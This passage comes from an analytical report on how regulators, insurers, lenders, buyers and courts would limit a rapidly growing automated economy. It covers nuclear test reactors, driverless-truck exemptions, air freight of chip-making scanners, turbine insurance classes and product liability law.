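Together the three plants would supply just under one gigawatt. Adding 100 gigawatts a year with 300-megawatt reactors would require licensing more than 300 reactors a year, though one licence application can cover several at a site. Fees from applicants and reactor owners pay for most of the NRC's work, but Congress sets its budget, so the agency cannot simply hire more reviewers when applications rise. Later applications for the same design should take less work.

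### Test reactors outside the usual licence

The Department of Energy can authorise some test reactors without an NRC licence. Another executive order from May 2025 directed it to get at least three advanced reactors to criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, by 4 July 2026. Four reactors met that deadline, according to POWER magazine's *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* (2026).

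Valar Atomics' reactor in Utah shows how quickly this route can work. The department approved a preliminary safety analysis in February 2026 and the final one in April, then checked whether the plant was ready to operate. POWER magazine's *Valar Atomic's Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical* (2026) reports that the reactor became critical on 18 June, on a site that was empty ground nine months earlier. The newsletter article *The Race to Criticality* (2026), by genathekernel, says the reactor powered an Nvidia chip on 1 July.

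These tests involve very little power. The Department of Energy (2026) describes Aalo Atomics' test as a "zero-power" demonstration, which confirms the physics of the core but does not show that the plant can make electricity for months. Valar's reactor was due to start at 100 kilowatts of heat. According to Rigzone's *4 US Advanced Nuclear Reactors Successfully Demonstrated, DOE Says*, Aalo plans a 10-megawatt reactor to power an onsite data centre in 2027. It still needs the NRC's approval to sell commercial plants. The Energy Department's route could shorten development and provide evidence for the NRC's review, but it does not yet allow companies to mass-produce commercial reactors.

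### The case for reactors

Reactors need much less land than solar farms. *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI* (2025) gives the example of a campus drawing 90% of its energy from the sun. Its solar panels cover 19.7 square miles, almost the area of Manhattan, while its gas plant covers 0.04 square miles and its batteries 0.12. A site this large may involve many properties and planning disputes.

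Land is plentiful enough for the early part of an expansion. The Paces, Scale Microgrids and Stripe researchers found room for 1,200 gigawatts of off-grid supply in the American Southwest alone. Generating ten times the world's present electricity would take about 3.5 million square kilometres of solar farms, slightly more than the area of India, at an average output of ten watts per square metre. Beyond that scale, land could become a serious limit, as it already is in small, crowded countries.

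Reactors also run through the winter, when solar output falls for months. Batteries can cover a night, but a battery that charges in July and discharges in January is used only once a year. *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* (2025), a preprint, estimates that a one-gigawatt campus could save $1.1 billion a year by storing hydrogen in underground salt caverns instead of relying only on batteries. That saving is about $126 per megawatt-hour, which suggests that a battery-only system would be expensive. Suitable salt formations exist only in some places.

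Backup gas is the easier option, but a campus that gets only a tenth of its energy from gas may still need enough generators to carry its full load on the worst day. It would then burn less fuel but still have to wait in the queue for turbines. Some data centres that train AI models could slow down on those days and need fewer generators. Emissions would also rise as the loop grows. If electricity demand rose tenfold, a system with 10% gas would burn as much gas as an all-gas system would at today's demand.

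Reactors would help, but most would arrive late. An economy that doubled every 1.54 years would be about nine times as large after the five years it might take to build a reactor. Even the federal goal of increasing American nuclear capacity from about 100 to 400 gigawatts by 2050 implies a doubling time of about 12 years. A loop in Arizona or the Sahara could reasonably go ahead without new reactors. Doing without them would be much harder in Finland, where solar panels produce very little power in winter.

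## Trucks and aircraft: moving goods without a new certified design

A growth loop has to carry ore, steel, robots and chips between its factories. In the United States, a company can sell a new truck without a safety regulator's approval, even if software drives it, although a diesel truck's engine needs a government certificate. But every new aircraft design needs a type certificate. The loop can do without new designs if existing aircraft can carry everything it has to fly.

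### How a new truck reaches the road

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the federal safety standards for vehicles, including those for brakes, lights and mirrors. Under self-certification, a truck maker chooses how to show that its vehicle meets the standards, such as by testing or engineering analysis, and attaches a label certifying that it does. A new maker must identify itself to NHTSA and follow the rules for vehicle identification numbers, but it does not need NHTSA's permission to sell its trucks.

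NHTSA checks vehicles afterwards by buying and testing some of them and investigating complaints. It can order a recall or seek fines, which may exceed $100 million for a related series of violations. Companies must also report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) counts 517 reported crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems from June to December 2025. By July 2026, the agency's contacts with companies about crash reports had led to seven recalls, some of which may involve driver-assistance systems.

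A new truck design does not need safety certification in the United States, but in the European Union it needs type approval. The maker applies to a national authority, such as Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority, and a designated technical service tests samples. The authority also checks that the factory can build trucks that match the approved design. The approval is valid throughout the EU, and the maker then issues a certificate of conformity with each truck.

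A United Nations forum adopted common technical rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, with the United States, China, Japan and Europe voting in favour. The draft required a safety management system, monitoring after deployment and a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is safe enough. NHTSA expects the rules to spare makers from rebuilding their safety evidence for every country. But countries will still differ on who judges that evidence. In Europe, an authority will judge it before sale, while in the United States makers would normally certify themselves to a performance standard, which NHTSA has only begun writing.

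### A driverless truck with an ordinary cab

Aurora, an American self-driving company, starts with a conventional heavy truck, the International LT, which has a steering wheel and pedals. Roush, an engineering firm, fits the sensors, computers and backup systems, according to Power Progress' *Aurora launches second-gen driverless trucks in U.S* (2026). The truck's maker has already certified the basic vehicle, and a firm that alters a new truck before its first sale must certify that it still complies. No federal standard covers how well the software drives. Aurora writes its own safety case and decides when the case is good enough.

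A bill in Congress would change what Aurora has to prove, but not who decides. FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework* explains that makers would have to certify to the Department of Transportation, through a safety case, that a driverless truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. The department would have two years to write the standard, and nothing would change on the road until then. Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026) reports that a House committee approved the bill by 62 votes to 2 in May 2026. Despite the article's title, the full House had not passed it.

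Aurora's trucks had driven nearly 440,000 miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, on ten routes across the southern United States. That is too few miles to show whether they prevent deaths. American heavy trucks have roughly 1.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so human drivers would probably have had none over that distance either.

Aurora had 109 heavy trucks in April 2026, though probably not all were driverless. In October it expected to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year and to be building 20 a week by early December, according to Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production*. One customer, Charger Logistics, has agreed to own and operate 500, with deliveries in 2027 and 2028. Aurora aims to have 30,000 trucks by 2030. If that means the end of 2030, the fleet would have to double about every six and a half months. A production line making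 1,000 trucks a year would add only 4,000 by then.

Its competitors are further behind on public highways. Kodiak has delivered more than 1,300 loads for IKEA with a safety observer in the cab, and as of October 2026 it was still months away from removing the observer, according to Land Line's *Expect to see more driverless trucks in 2027* (2026).

### Removing the cab

A truck built without a cab is cheaper and lighter, but several safety standards require equipment meant for a driver: windscreen wipers, mirrors, a display of the selected gear, and brake controls and warning lights that a driver can reach or see. A maker that cannot meet such a requirement needs an exemption from NHTSA under Part 555 of the federal vehicle regulations.

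NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* sets out four grounds:

| Ground for exemption | Limit on numbers | Longest production period |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance would cause the maker substantial economic hardship | Open only to makers of up to about 10,000 vehicles a year | 3 years |
| Helps develop a new safety feature at least as safe as the standard | 2,500 vehicles a year | 2 years |
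| Helps develop a low-emission vehicle without an unreasonable loss of safety | 2,500 vehicles a year | 2 years |
| The vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies | 2,500 vehicles a year | 2 years |

NHTSA publishes the application, invites comments and then decides whether the exemption meets one of these grounds and serves the public interest. Vehicles built during the exemption can stay in use after it ends, subject to its conditions. If the maker files a complete renewal application at least 60 days before the exemption ends, it can keep producing vehicles until NHTSA decides.

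Exemption reviews have been slow. Nuro, which makes small delivery vehicles, waited about 15 months for an exemption granted in 2020. General Motors applied in 2022 for an exemption for a robotaxi without a steering wheel, then abandoned the vehicle in 2024 before receiving a decision. In NHTSA's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Streamlines Exemption Process*, Duffy acknowledges that the process had been "taking years".

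Since June 2025, NHTSA has granted exemptions with an initial "operational authorization", which it can widen or tighten as the software changes. It no longer tries to settle at the start every condition that might apply over a vehicle's life. Since July 2026, it has also allowed vehicles built before an exemption is granted to qualify for it. A maker can therefore start production during the review, although it may be left with vehicles it cannot sell.

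Amazon's subsidiary Zoox was the first robotaxi maker to get a commercial exemption. The exemption covers parts of eight standards, according to *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026), a summary by the law firm Hunton, but Zoox still needs permission from the states where it operates.

Even with faster reviews, a maker limited to 2,500 trucks a year would supply only about 1% of the heavy trucks that Americans buy in a normal year, and would need 12 years to build the fleet Aurora wants. Congress set the limit in statute, so NHTSA cannot raise it. In July 2026 the Transportation Department asked Congress to lift "restrictive deployment caps", according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026).

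Changing the standards would make many exemptions unnecessary. In March 2026, NHTSA proposed dropping the requirements for wipers, defrosters and gear displays in automated vehicles without manual controls. Its brake proposal, from June, covers only light vehicles. For heavy trucks, it had so far published research on how the brake and stability standards might change. Cars without manual controls will therefore probably stop needing exemptions before cabless trucks do.

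A loop could simply keep the cab and controls, which make up about 10% of a vehicle's cost on Binder's rough estimate.

### Warning triangles

NHTSA regulates truck makers, while the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) regulates companies that operate trucks. One FMCSA rule held up driverless trucking for more than three years because it requires the driver of a stopped truck to set out warning devices, which a truck with nobody aboard cannot do. The rule applies when a truck stops on a highway or its shoulder. The driver has ten minutes to place the devices, typically one triangle about 10 feet away and others about 100 feet in front and behind.

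In 2023, Aurora and Waymo, Google's sister company, asked to use flashing lights mounted on the cab instead of the required warning devices. FMCSA (2024) refused. Aurora sued, then dropped the case after FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements Terms and Conditions* (2025) let it use the lights for three months from October 2025. Further waivers followed, and on 7 October 2026 the agency granted a five-year exemption, according to Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026).

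The evidence for the lights is thin. In FMCSA's notice of Aurora's application, *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026), Aurora reports that 34 trucks drove over 500,000 miles under the first waiver without a fault in the lights or a collision while they were flashing. But the lights were on for less than ten hours in total. People must also have been aboard for some of those miles, because the total exceeds all of Aurora's driverless mileage up to the end of June. Aurora also submitted two studies from 2022, one sponsored by Waymo and one of its own.

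The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers, objected that cab lights might fail or be useless if the truck lay on its side. FMCSA answered that warning triangles also fall over, that drivers misplace them or are too badly hurt to put them out, and that it had no data suggesting the lights would fail more often. The exchange shows how little anyone has measured, but cab lights do have a real advantage because nobody has to walk along a highway to switch them on.

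Under the exemption, the lights must start within five minutes of a stop, and operators must report relevant crashes within five days (*FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles*, 2026). Any qualifying operator can use the exemption after notifying FMCSA, so thousands of trucks can use it without another agency decision. A van driver, Kostas Giannoulias, has challenged the earlier waivers in a federal appeals court. On 5 October the court declined to suspend them, and he asked it to reconsider the same day.

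### Inspections, loads and state law

Driverless trucks must still pass inspections. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an association of inspection agencies and industry, has a programme for specially trained staff to examine an automated truck before it leaves the depot. Participating states can then let the truck bypass roadside inspection stations. If an inspection took an hour, 30,000 trucks setting out once a day would need about 3,750 inspectors working eight-hour shifts each day. The operator can employ the inspectors itself, so their number can grow with the fleet.

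Dangerous loads are harder to move without a driver. Aurora did not ask for its exemption to cover loads that require a hazardous-materials endorsement on a driver's licence, which include many of the gases chip factories use. The House bill would require a person in any automated truck carrying goods that need hazard placards. A loop would need drivers for these loads, on-site production of the materials, or pipelines to deliver them.

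States decide whether driverless trucks may use their roads. Texas, where Aurora began, has required commercial operators to hold a state authorisation since May 2026. California long barred driverless trucks over 10,000 pounds and proposed a permit system for them in 2025. These permits cover the operator and its routes, but a refusal keeps trucks off the road much as a failed product approval would. States may also tighten their rules if accidents mount. In July 2026, NHTSA warned developers of "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency crews, including by driving into active emergency scenes.

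### The engine needs a government certificate

Manufacturers can self-certify a truck's safety but not its exhaust emissions. Under the Clean Air Act, nobody may sell a new highway engine in the United States without a certificate of conformity from EPA. New diesel engines for excavators, bulldozers and other off-road machines need one too. To apply, the manufacturer groups similar engines into a family, tests a representative engine, estimates how its emissions will rise with wear, and sends EPA the results.

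Each EPA engine certificate covers one engine family for one model year. Unlike an aircraft type certificate, it needs renewal even if the engine stays the same, though the maker can often reuse its old test data. A truck or excavator builder can buy engines that another company has certified. EPA certification would be mostly routine for a loop that copied existing machines, but a new engine would need a new certificate.

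Electric machines mostly avoid this step. An electric excavator, for example, has no engine to certify. Heavy electric trucks used to need a certificate for the whole vehicle, mainly under greenhouse-gas rules. EPA repealed those rules in February 2026, so these trucks now seem to need no certificate. Electric cars and vans still need one because EPA counts them in each maker's average for smog-forming pollution. States and environmental groups have challenged the repeal in court, and if they win, heavy electric trucks could need certificates again.

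| Vehicle | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Diesel highway truck | Maker certifies safety; EPA certifies the engine | Authority approves the vehicle type and its engine |
| Electric highway truck | Maker certifies safety; probably no emission certificate | Authority approves the vehicle type |
| Diesel excavator or mine truck | No general safety approval; EPA certifies the engine | Maker declares the machine safe; authority approves the engine |
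| Electric excavator or mine truck | No general product approval | Maker declares the machine safe |

The last two rows cover machines that stay off public roads. In the EU, a notified body would also have to assess any safety function in these machines that keeps learning, as it would for a robot arm.

### Mines, ports and factory yards

US vehicle standards apply only to vehicles made mainly for public roads. A truck that never leaves a mine, port or factory yard needs no Part 555 exemption, whether or not it has a cab, and FMCSA's rule on warning triangles does not apply to it. Workplace and mine-safety rules still protect the people nearby. The main exception to this freedom is underground mines with explosive gas, where the US mine-safety agency must approve much of the equipment in advance.

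Automation came early to these places. Driverless vehicles have carried containers at a terminal in Rotterdam since 1993, and the Japanese manufacturer Komatsu put driverless haul trucks into a Chilean copper mine in 2008. Kodiak removed the driver from its trucks on private roads in the Texas oilfields before it was ready to do so on a highway.

A growth loop could use this by putting its mines, smelters and factories on one large private site. Its trucks would need to meet road rules only when they left the site, and the smaller mobile robots inside the buildings would not be subject to them. But few places have ore, flat land and a port together, and the site would need many permits.

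### What has to fly

Aircraft carry about a third of world trade by value but less than 1% by weight. Chips make up a good part of that value. There seems to be no worldwide figure for the share of chips or chip-making tools that goes by air, but South Korea, one of the largest chip exporters, sends well over 90% of its chips by air, measured by value. Toolmakers usually fly their most delicate machines too, while pumps and other support equipment can go by sea.

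A standard EUV chip scanner weighs about 180 tonnes. ASML packs it into some 40 containers, which fill about 20 trucks and three Boeing 747 freighters. The 65 scanners that ASML expected to ship in 2026 would need about 195 flights. If one freighter makes 150 long round trips a year, two freighters could carry all 65 scanners, and 13 could carry ten times as many.

Two or three more freighters would be enough to carry the chips. On the earlier assumption of 2.5 million AI processors per scanner, 65 scanners would support about 160 million processors a year. At 0.2 kilograms each, including packing, they would weigh 32,000 tonnes, or about 320 loads of 100 tonnes. The world already has more than 2,000 freighters, and passenger jets also carry a great deal of cargo under their cabins.

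Fast growth would also make flying attractive for heavier goods. If a sea voyage takes 27 days longer than a flight, the delay adds about 4.5% to a machine's effective cost at Binder's growth rate of 0.59 a year. If air freight costs $5 more per kilogram than sea freight, flying then makes sense for goods worth more than about $110 per kilogram. At an ordinary interest rate of 8%, the threshold would be about $850.

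A $30,000 humanoid weighing 66 kilograms is worth about $450 per kilogram, so a company would normally send it by sea today but by air in a fast-growing loop. Flying ten million of these robots a year would occupy about 44 cargo aircraft. Steel and most machine tools are worth far too little per kilogram to justify air freight, so they would still go by sea.

If there were too few aircraft, companies could ship robots by sea at that 4.5% penalty. Scanners are harder to ship this way because they need protection from vibration, salt air and changes in temperature. But with suitable packing, a month at sea would lengthen the 26 months from order to production by only about 4%. Companies could also put new factories near their suppliers and deliver by road.

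Ships need certification too. A classification society, such as Lloyd's Register or DNV, normally approves a new ship's design and inspects each ship built from it during construction, often on behalf of the country where the owner registers the ship. These societies can expand with demand, as private testing laboratories can. The loop can also keep building ships from approved plans.

### More copies of an approved aircraft

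New freighter and engine designs need type certificates, but makers can keep building models that already have them. Companies can also convert used passenger jets into freighters using designs that regulators have already approved for several common models.

Aviation regulators can still limit how many copies of a certified design are built. The FAA must issue an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft, though it may delegate much of that work. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024, the agency capped Boeing's production of the model at 38 a month, then raised the cap to 42 in October 2025. A loop that doubled aircraft production every year would need the FAA to trust its factories as well as the design.

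New rules can also end production of an approved design. From 2028, American rules require newly built large jets to meet a fuel-efficiency standard, which Boeing's 777 freighter does not meet. Boeing asked the FAA in December 2025 for permission to sell 35 more. The planned successors, the 777-8F and the Airbus A350F, are new versions that regulators must certify before airlines can use them. A loop can therefore do without newly certified freighters only as long as the existing fleet lasts or governments allow exceptions to such rules. That could be a long time, because moving scanners and chips takes only a handful of aircraft.

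Small cargo drones do little to change this. In the United States, a drone under 55 pounds can fly commercially without a type certificate if it stays within the pilot's sight and follows other limits. Longer delivery flights have generally needed a certified design or an exemption. In August 2025 the FAA proposed letting makers of drones up to 1,320 pounds declare that their products meet accepted standards, which would be close to self-certification. A drone of that size might bring a spare part to a stopped production line, but it could not lift the larger pieces of a scanner.

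## Insurers, lenders, buyers and courts as approvers

Most of the growth loop's hardware can legally be sold without government approval. But a buyer may be unable to insure or finance it, and a large customer may insist on months of its own tests. This is a serious objection to the thesis, because insurers, lenders and customers could delay a new design for as long as a regulator would.

### How insurers class a new gas turbine

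Insurers that cover machinery breakdown want to know how long a gas turbine model has run before they offer normal terms. EPRI described three classes in a 2006 report:

| Class | How long it lasts | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Until the model has run for several thousand hours | The maker must carry much of the financial risk |
| Unproven | Until one to three leading units have each run for more than 8,000 hours | The insurer may exclude some components and any defects in design or manufacture |
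| Proven | From then on | Premiums and deductibles fall, though the insurer may still exclude some high-risk parts |

A turbine running continuously reaches 8,000 hours in about 11 months. Turbomachinery Magazine's *Short- And Long-Term GT Validation* (2014) argues that short tests cannot replace this experience, because some faults develop only after long exposure to heat, as metal under load slowly stretches and the blades' protective coatings age. Its author worked for Mitsubishi Hitachi, which tests new turbines in its own power station, so he had a reason to favour long trials. EPRI reports a preference for extensive testing at the maker's site over testing in the field. The two methods probably find different faults, because a test stand can run a turbine at speeds that a grid connection doesn't allow, but only long service shows slow wear.

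While a turbine is unproven, its owner pays a higher premium and a larger deductible. *Managing Technological Risk in the New Era of Advanced Gas Turbines*, an article by the insurance broker Aon, adds that insurers may replace a clause called LEG 2 with a stricter one called LEG 1. Suppose badly designed blades break and cause $20 million of damage in total, and replacing them before they broke would have cost $2 million. The insurer would pay roughly $18 million, less the deductible, under LEG 2 and nothing under LEG 1.

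Combined Cycle Journal's *ACGTUG* reports that one of three insurers on a November 2023 panel still classed GE's 7F.05 turbine as unproven after 11 years. That insurer had once taken the model off its unproven list, but put it back after compressor problems continued and GE redesigned the components. One insurer on the panel requires the first two leading units to get through a major overhaul without serious trouble or redesigned components. If the maker redesigns a critical part, the count starts again. One owner's HA turbine, a newer GE model, was still unproven after 32,000 hours. Under such a rule, a loop that improved its turbines every year might never have a proven one.

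The insurer FM Global no longer relies on the 8,000-hour rule. Lee, who works for the company, explains in *A new approach to managing evolving risks in gas turbine technology* that a turbine used only for short periods each day could take many years to run 8,000 hours, and that makers keep changing their designs. FM Global now prefers to agree with the maker and the client on how to validate each new turbine. Lee also says the company's clients have about 20 turbine failures a year at an average cost of $100 million. The $100 million is more plausible as a yearly total than as the cost of each failure.

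If Boom delivers its first Superpower in mid-2027 and the turbine runs continuously, it will reach 8,000 hours around mid-2028 and 32,000 hours early in 2031. Boom hopes to build 75 turbines in 2028 and 2029, so many early buyers could own a machine that insurers consider unproven. Experience with aircraft engines would be of limited help because, according to EPRI, those engines spend only 150 to 300 hours at take-off temperature between overhauls.

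### Product standards written by an insurer

FM Global, now called FM, also tests products and publishes engineering rules known as data sheets. FM Global's *DC Battery Systems* (2021), a data sheet for standby batteries, tells clients to use "FM Approved" equipment wherever it is available. For emergency duties such as operating switchgear, it recommends lead-acid or nickel-cadmium batteries because they are less likely to catch fire than lithium-ion ones.

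A separate data sheet covers the fire risk of lithium-ion storage. Martin (2019), in *FM Global delivers new fire protection and installation guide*, reports that the company based its guidance on small- and large-scale fire tests, including tests of safe distances from other objects. The 2023 edition of the data sheet calls for at least 5 feet between outdoor containers of iron phosphate cells and 13 feet between containers of NMC cells. These distances take up land but add hardly any time to a project.

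FM's rules are not law, and FM accepts alternatives that an engineering study supports, but a buyer can make the rules a condition of sale. JEA, a utility in Florida, attached FM Global's *Gas Turbines* (2019) to the documents for a purchase, so suppliers had to consider the insurer's recommendations as well as the law.

### What lenders want from a solar module

A bank that finances a solar farm usually lends to a company that owns nothing else, so it has little to recover its money from if the modules fail. It therefore hires an independent engineer to review the modules' test results, the factory, the warranty and the forecast of the farm's electricity output. For a battery project, the engineer also reviews fire tests and how quickly the cells lose capacity. The industry calls equipment that satisfies lenders "bankable". Lenders also require insurance, so an insurer's doubts about a machine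 can stop the loan.

Lenders often want tests that go beyond certification. Kiwa PVEL's *The 2026 PV Module Reliability Scorecard* (2026), a testing laboratory's yearly report, compares its own programme with the certification tests:

| Test | Certification | Kiwa PVEL | Designs with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated heating and cooling | 200 cycles | 600 cycles | 37% |
| Hot, damp air | 1,000 hours | 2,000 hours | 32% |
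| High voltage between cells and frame | 96 hours | 192 hours | 15% |

A "design" here means an exact combination of materials, because two modules with the same model name may contain different glass or plastic. Across all the tests, 61% of designs and 87% of manufacturers had at least one failure. Manufacturers can still legally sell modules that fail these longer tests. Kiwa PVEL sells testing and reports, so it benefits if lenders distrust ordinary certificates.

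Lenders have some reason for their distrust. In the early 2010s, manufacturers put a polyamide backsheet, the plastic layer behind the cells, on several gigawatts of certified modules. Many of the sheets cracked after a few years outdoors.

The longer damp-heat test takes 83 days. The 600 heating and cooling cycles take 150 days at the slowest permitted rate of six hours per cycle. A laboratory can run the two tests at the same time on different samples, so a new module design might need about half a year, including preparation. The maker can sell the module meanwhile, but mostly to buyers who don't need bank financing.

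Banks rarely publish how much a good test report lowers the interest rate. As an illustration, one extra percentage point on a 25-year loan at 6% raises the yearly payments by about 10%, which could ruin a solar project today. In an economy growing at 0.59 a year, however, investments would earn returns close to that rate, so an extra percentage point of interest would hardly matter compared with a six-month wait for a lender's approval.

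### Approval by the buyer

Power companies have long tried to avoid buying "serial number one" of any machine, according to *Turbine technology maturity*, a Power Magazine article on how the engineering firm Bechtel evaluates turbines. Buyers typically asked for 8,000 to 16,000 hours of operation before buying. Their caution seems reasonable, because eight of 37 recently installed gas turbines missed their guaranteed output and 11 missed their guaranteed efficiency.

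The car industry has a more detailed procedure, the Production Part Approval Process. A supplier makes a trial run, normally of at least 300 parts, using the tools, workers and site it will use for regular production. It measures the parts and sends the customer samples and a file that includes drawings, test results and an analysis of what could go wrong. For important dimensions, the average measurement should normally be at least five standard deviations from the nearest tolerance limit. The customer then approves the part, accepts it for a limited time or rejects it.

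Carmakers also expect chips to pass AEC-Q100, a set of stress tests written by an industry council. In one test, the chipmaker runs 77 chips from each of three production lots at high temperature for 1,000 hours, and none of the 231 may fail. If 1% of chips were weak enough to fail, a sample of 231 would still have about a 10% chance of passing. The chipmaker does the testing and each customer decides whether the results are good enough, without any certification from the council.

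Suppose a company has finished the design of a new motor-control chip for an electric truck. The durations below are illustrative.

| Step | Who carries it out | Months for a new chip | Months if production moves to another fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make three production lots | Chipmaker | 4 | 4 |
| Run the AEC-Q100 tests | Chipmaker | 3 | 3 |
| Build and test the controller that uses the chip | Controller maker | 4 | 1 |
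| Trial run and approval file | Controller maker | 1 | 1 |
| Review and vehicle tests | Truck maker | 3 | 2 |
| Total | | 15 | 11 |

No public authority is involved in these steps, yet a loop doubling every 1.2 years would more than double in those 15 months. The last column is more troubling for a growth loop, because a car company approves a part from a particular process at a particular site, whereas a type certificate covers copies of a design. If the supplier changes its tools, materials or factory, it must tell the customer and may need a new approval. Chipmakers usually send a notice at least 90 days before they ship changed parts, and car companies often want six months' notice or more. A loop that kept opening new factories would therefore need new approvals even if its designs stayed the same.

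Buyers can approve parts much faster in an emergency. In February 1997, a fire destroyed the Aisin factory that made nearly all of Toyota's brake proportioning valves, and Toyota's assembly lines stopped within days. Other companies, some of which had never made a brake part, set up production from Aisin's drawings. The first usable valves arrived within four days of the fire, and Toyota's output was close to normal about a week after it. A new chip would have taken longer, because the valve was a mechanical part with a known design. Still, the case suggests that much of the usual approval time reflects caution that a buyer can choose to give up.

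### What courts ask after an injury

The threat of lawsuits influences what makers are willing to sell, even though courts do not approve products in advance. Under American product liability law, an injured person can usually win by showing that the product differed from its intended design, that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, or that the warnings were inadequate. A product that breaks a mandatory safety rule is generally considered defective, but a jury may still find a compliant design unsafe because compliance is usually only evidence in the maker's favour.

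In some courts the jury may not hear evidence that a product met safety standards. Michael Sullivan, a carpenter, fell through a mobile scaffold in Pennsylvania in 2015. The manufacturer, Werner, wanted to show that the scaffold met OSHA's rules and an industry standard, but the trial court excluded the evidence and the jury awarded $2.5 million. The state's supreme court upheld that result in December 2023. Most other states would have allowed the evidence. The case took eight and a half years. An economy doubling every 1.2 years would grow more than a hundredfold in that time, so courts would be judging robots that their makers had replaced years earlier.

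Certification sometimes gives a maker more protection against lawsuits. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that the strictest form of federal approval for medical devices blocks most state-law claims against an approved design. A robot arm has no such approval, so its maker can sell it sooner but has a weaker defence in court.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects caused by updates under their control. An injured person does not have to prove negligence. Courts must presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence. They must also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and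 the injured person shows that a defect is likely.

A company that wrongly declares its robot safe under the Machinery Regulation would therefore start a European case at a disadvantage. If it followed a harmonised standard, it would have good evidence of care, but an injured person could still show that the robot was less safe than people were entitled to expect. The Directive covers injuries to people and damage to private property, but not damage to property used only for business, so a factory owner whose robot wrecks a production line has to rely on a contract or other national law.

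### A company that takes its own risks

A start-up that sells turbines to outside customers faces all of these obstacles. Its customers want insurance, the insurer wants operating hours, and the start-up cannot accumulate hours without customers. It can sometimes get those hours by finding a plant owner willing to host tests. The German power company E.ON gave Siemens open access to a plant for testing a new model, and Power Magazine suggested that Siemens might offer E.ON better commercial terms in return. Aon describes another arrangement, in which the manufacturer covers losses that insurers will not. A small manufacturer may not have enough money to make that promise credible.

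A large company can use its own equipment instead. Power Magazine's *Rigorous Turbine Validation Process Produces Sustained Reliability Exceeding 99%* describes how Mitsubishi Hitachi usually runs a prototype commercially in its own power station for one or two years before offering the model to customers. Selling the electricity helps pay for the test. The company needs nobody else's permission to begin the trial, although the trial is no shorter.

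SpaceX comes closer to the kind of company that might run a growth loop. It builds its Starlink satellites, launches them on its own rockets and does not insure them. In February 2022, a solar storm destroyed up to 40 of 49 newly launched satellites, and SpaceX launched another batch less than three weeks after launching those 49. Tesla has told investors that it carries less insurance than many other companies, and in some cases none. Technology companies have also bought unproven power equipment. Google became the first customer for Bloom Energy's fuel cells in 2008, although it bought only 400 kilowatts.

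Self-insurance is cheaper for larger companies. Suppose each turbine has a 2% chance a year of a failure that costs $20 million. Such a loss might ruin the owner of one turbine. The owner of 1,000 turbines would expect 20 failures a year, costing $400 million. In most years the total would be between about $220 million and $580 million, which the company could budget for.

That calculation assumes the failures are independent. If all 1,000 turbines had the same badly designed blade, they might fail within months of one another. GE's blade problem in 2018 was a shared fault of this kind. A loop that grew by copying identical machines would be unusually exposed to this risk, and an insurer's demand for operating hours partly protects against it.

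A company that insures itself still has duties to other people. American law requires a launch company to show that it can pay for damage to outsiders, normally by buying insurance. In the United States, workers' compensation is generally an employee's only claim against an employer, even if the employer built the machine that caused the injury. A company that makes robots for its own factories therefore avoids most US product lawsuits. The EU's new Directive counts a company that makes a product for its own use as a manufacturer, although national accident insurance may limit claims by its own staff.

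Governments can take over the risk when insurers refuse it. In 1976, American insurers refused to cover the makers of a swine flu vaccine, who would not supply it without protection from lawsuits. In August, Congress passed a law making the federal government the defendant in any such suits, and vaccinations began on 1 October. The government later paid roughly $100 million in claims. A government that considered robot factories vital to national security could presumably do the same for them.

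### Private approval during a boom

Private approvers do not seem to loosen or tighten simply because demand is high. EPRI reports that insurers lost money on gas turbines in the 1990s and raised premiums and deductibles in 2001 and 2002, but that premiums were falling by 2004 and 2005. EPRI concluded that supply and demand for insurance drove these swings more than measured technical risk did.

A similar cycle followed in construction insurance. Kendle (2021), a broker at Marsh, says rates began to fall and cover to widen about 18 years earlier, as new capital entered the market. Large claims then led insurers to tighten their terms from about early 2020, most sharply for prototype technology such as advanced gas turbines.

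Solar module testing has become stricter after failures in the field. Kiwa PVEL (2026) revised its test programme in April to deal with weak frames, severe hail and glass that broke spontaneously. According to PV Tech's *Kiwa PVEL updates module testing programme, aims to tackle glass breakage*, 66% of manufacturers had at least one test failure in 2024 and 83% did in 2025. The share reached 87% in 2026. Cheaper materials may explain part of the increase, but the laboratory has also changed some of its tests.

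Buyers who badly need equipment may be the first approvers to relax their requirements. During the 2021 chip shortage, Tesla designed and tested 19 new variants of its controllers, and Elon Musk said its engineers had rewritten the software for substitute chips within weeks. Crusoe ordered 29 turbines from Boom before anyone had run a complete one.

In a growth loop, competition for business might lead insurers and buyers to accept new designs before their faults appear. If turbine production doubled every 1.2 years and every maker switched to a new model at once, that model would make up about 41% of all turbines ever built by the time its first unit had run for 8,000 hours. A serious fault found then could lead insurers to withdraw cover from every unit of that model at the same time.
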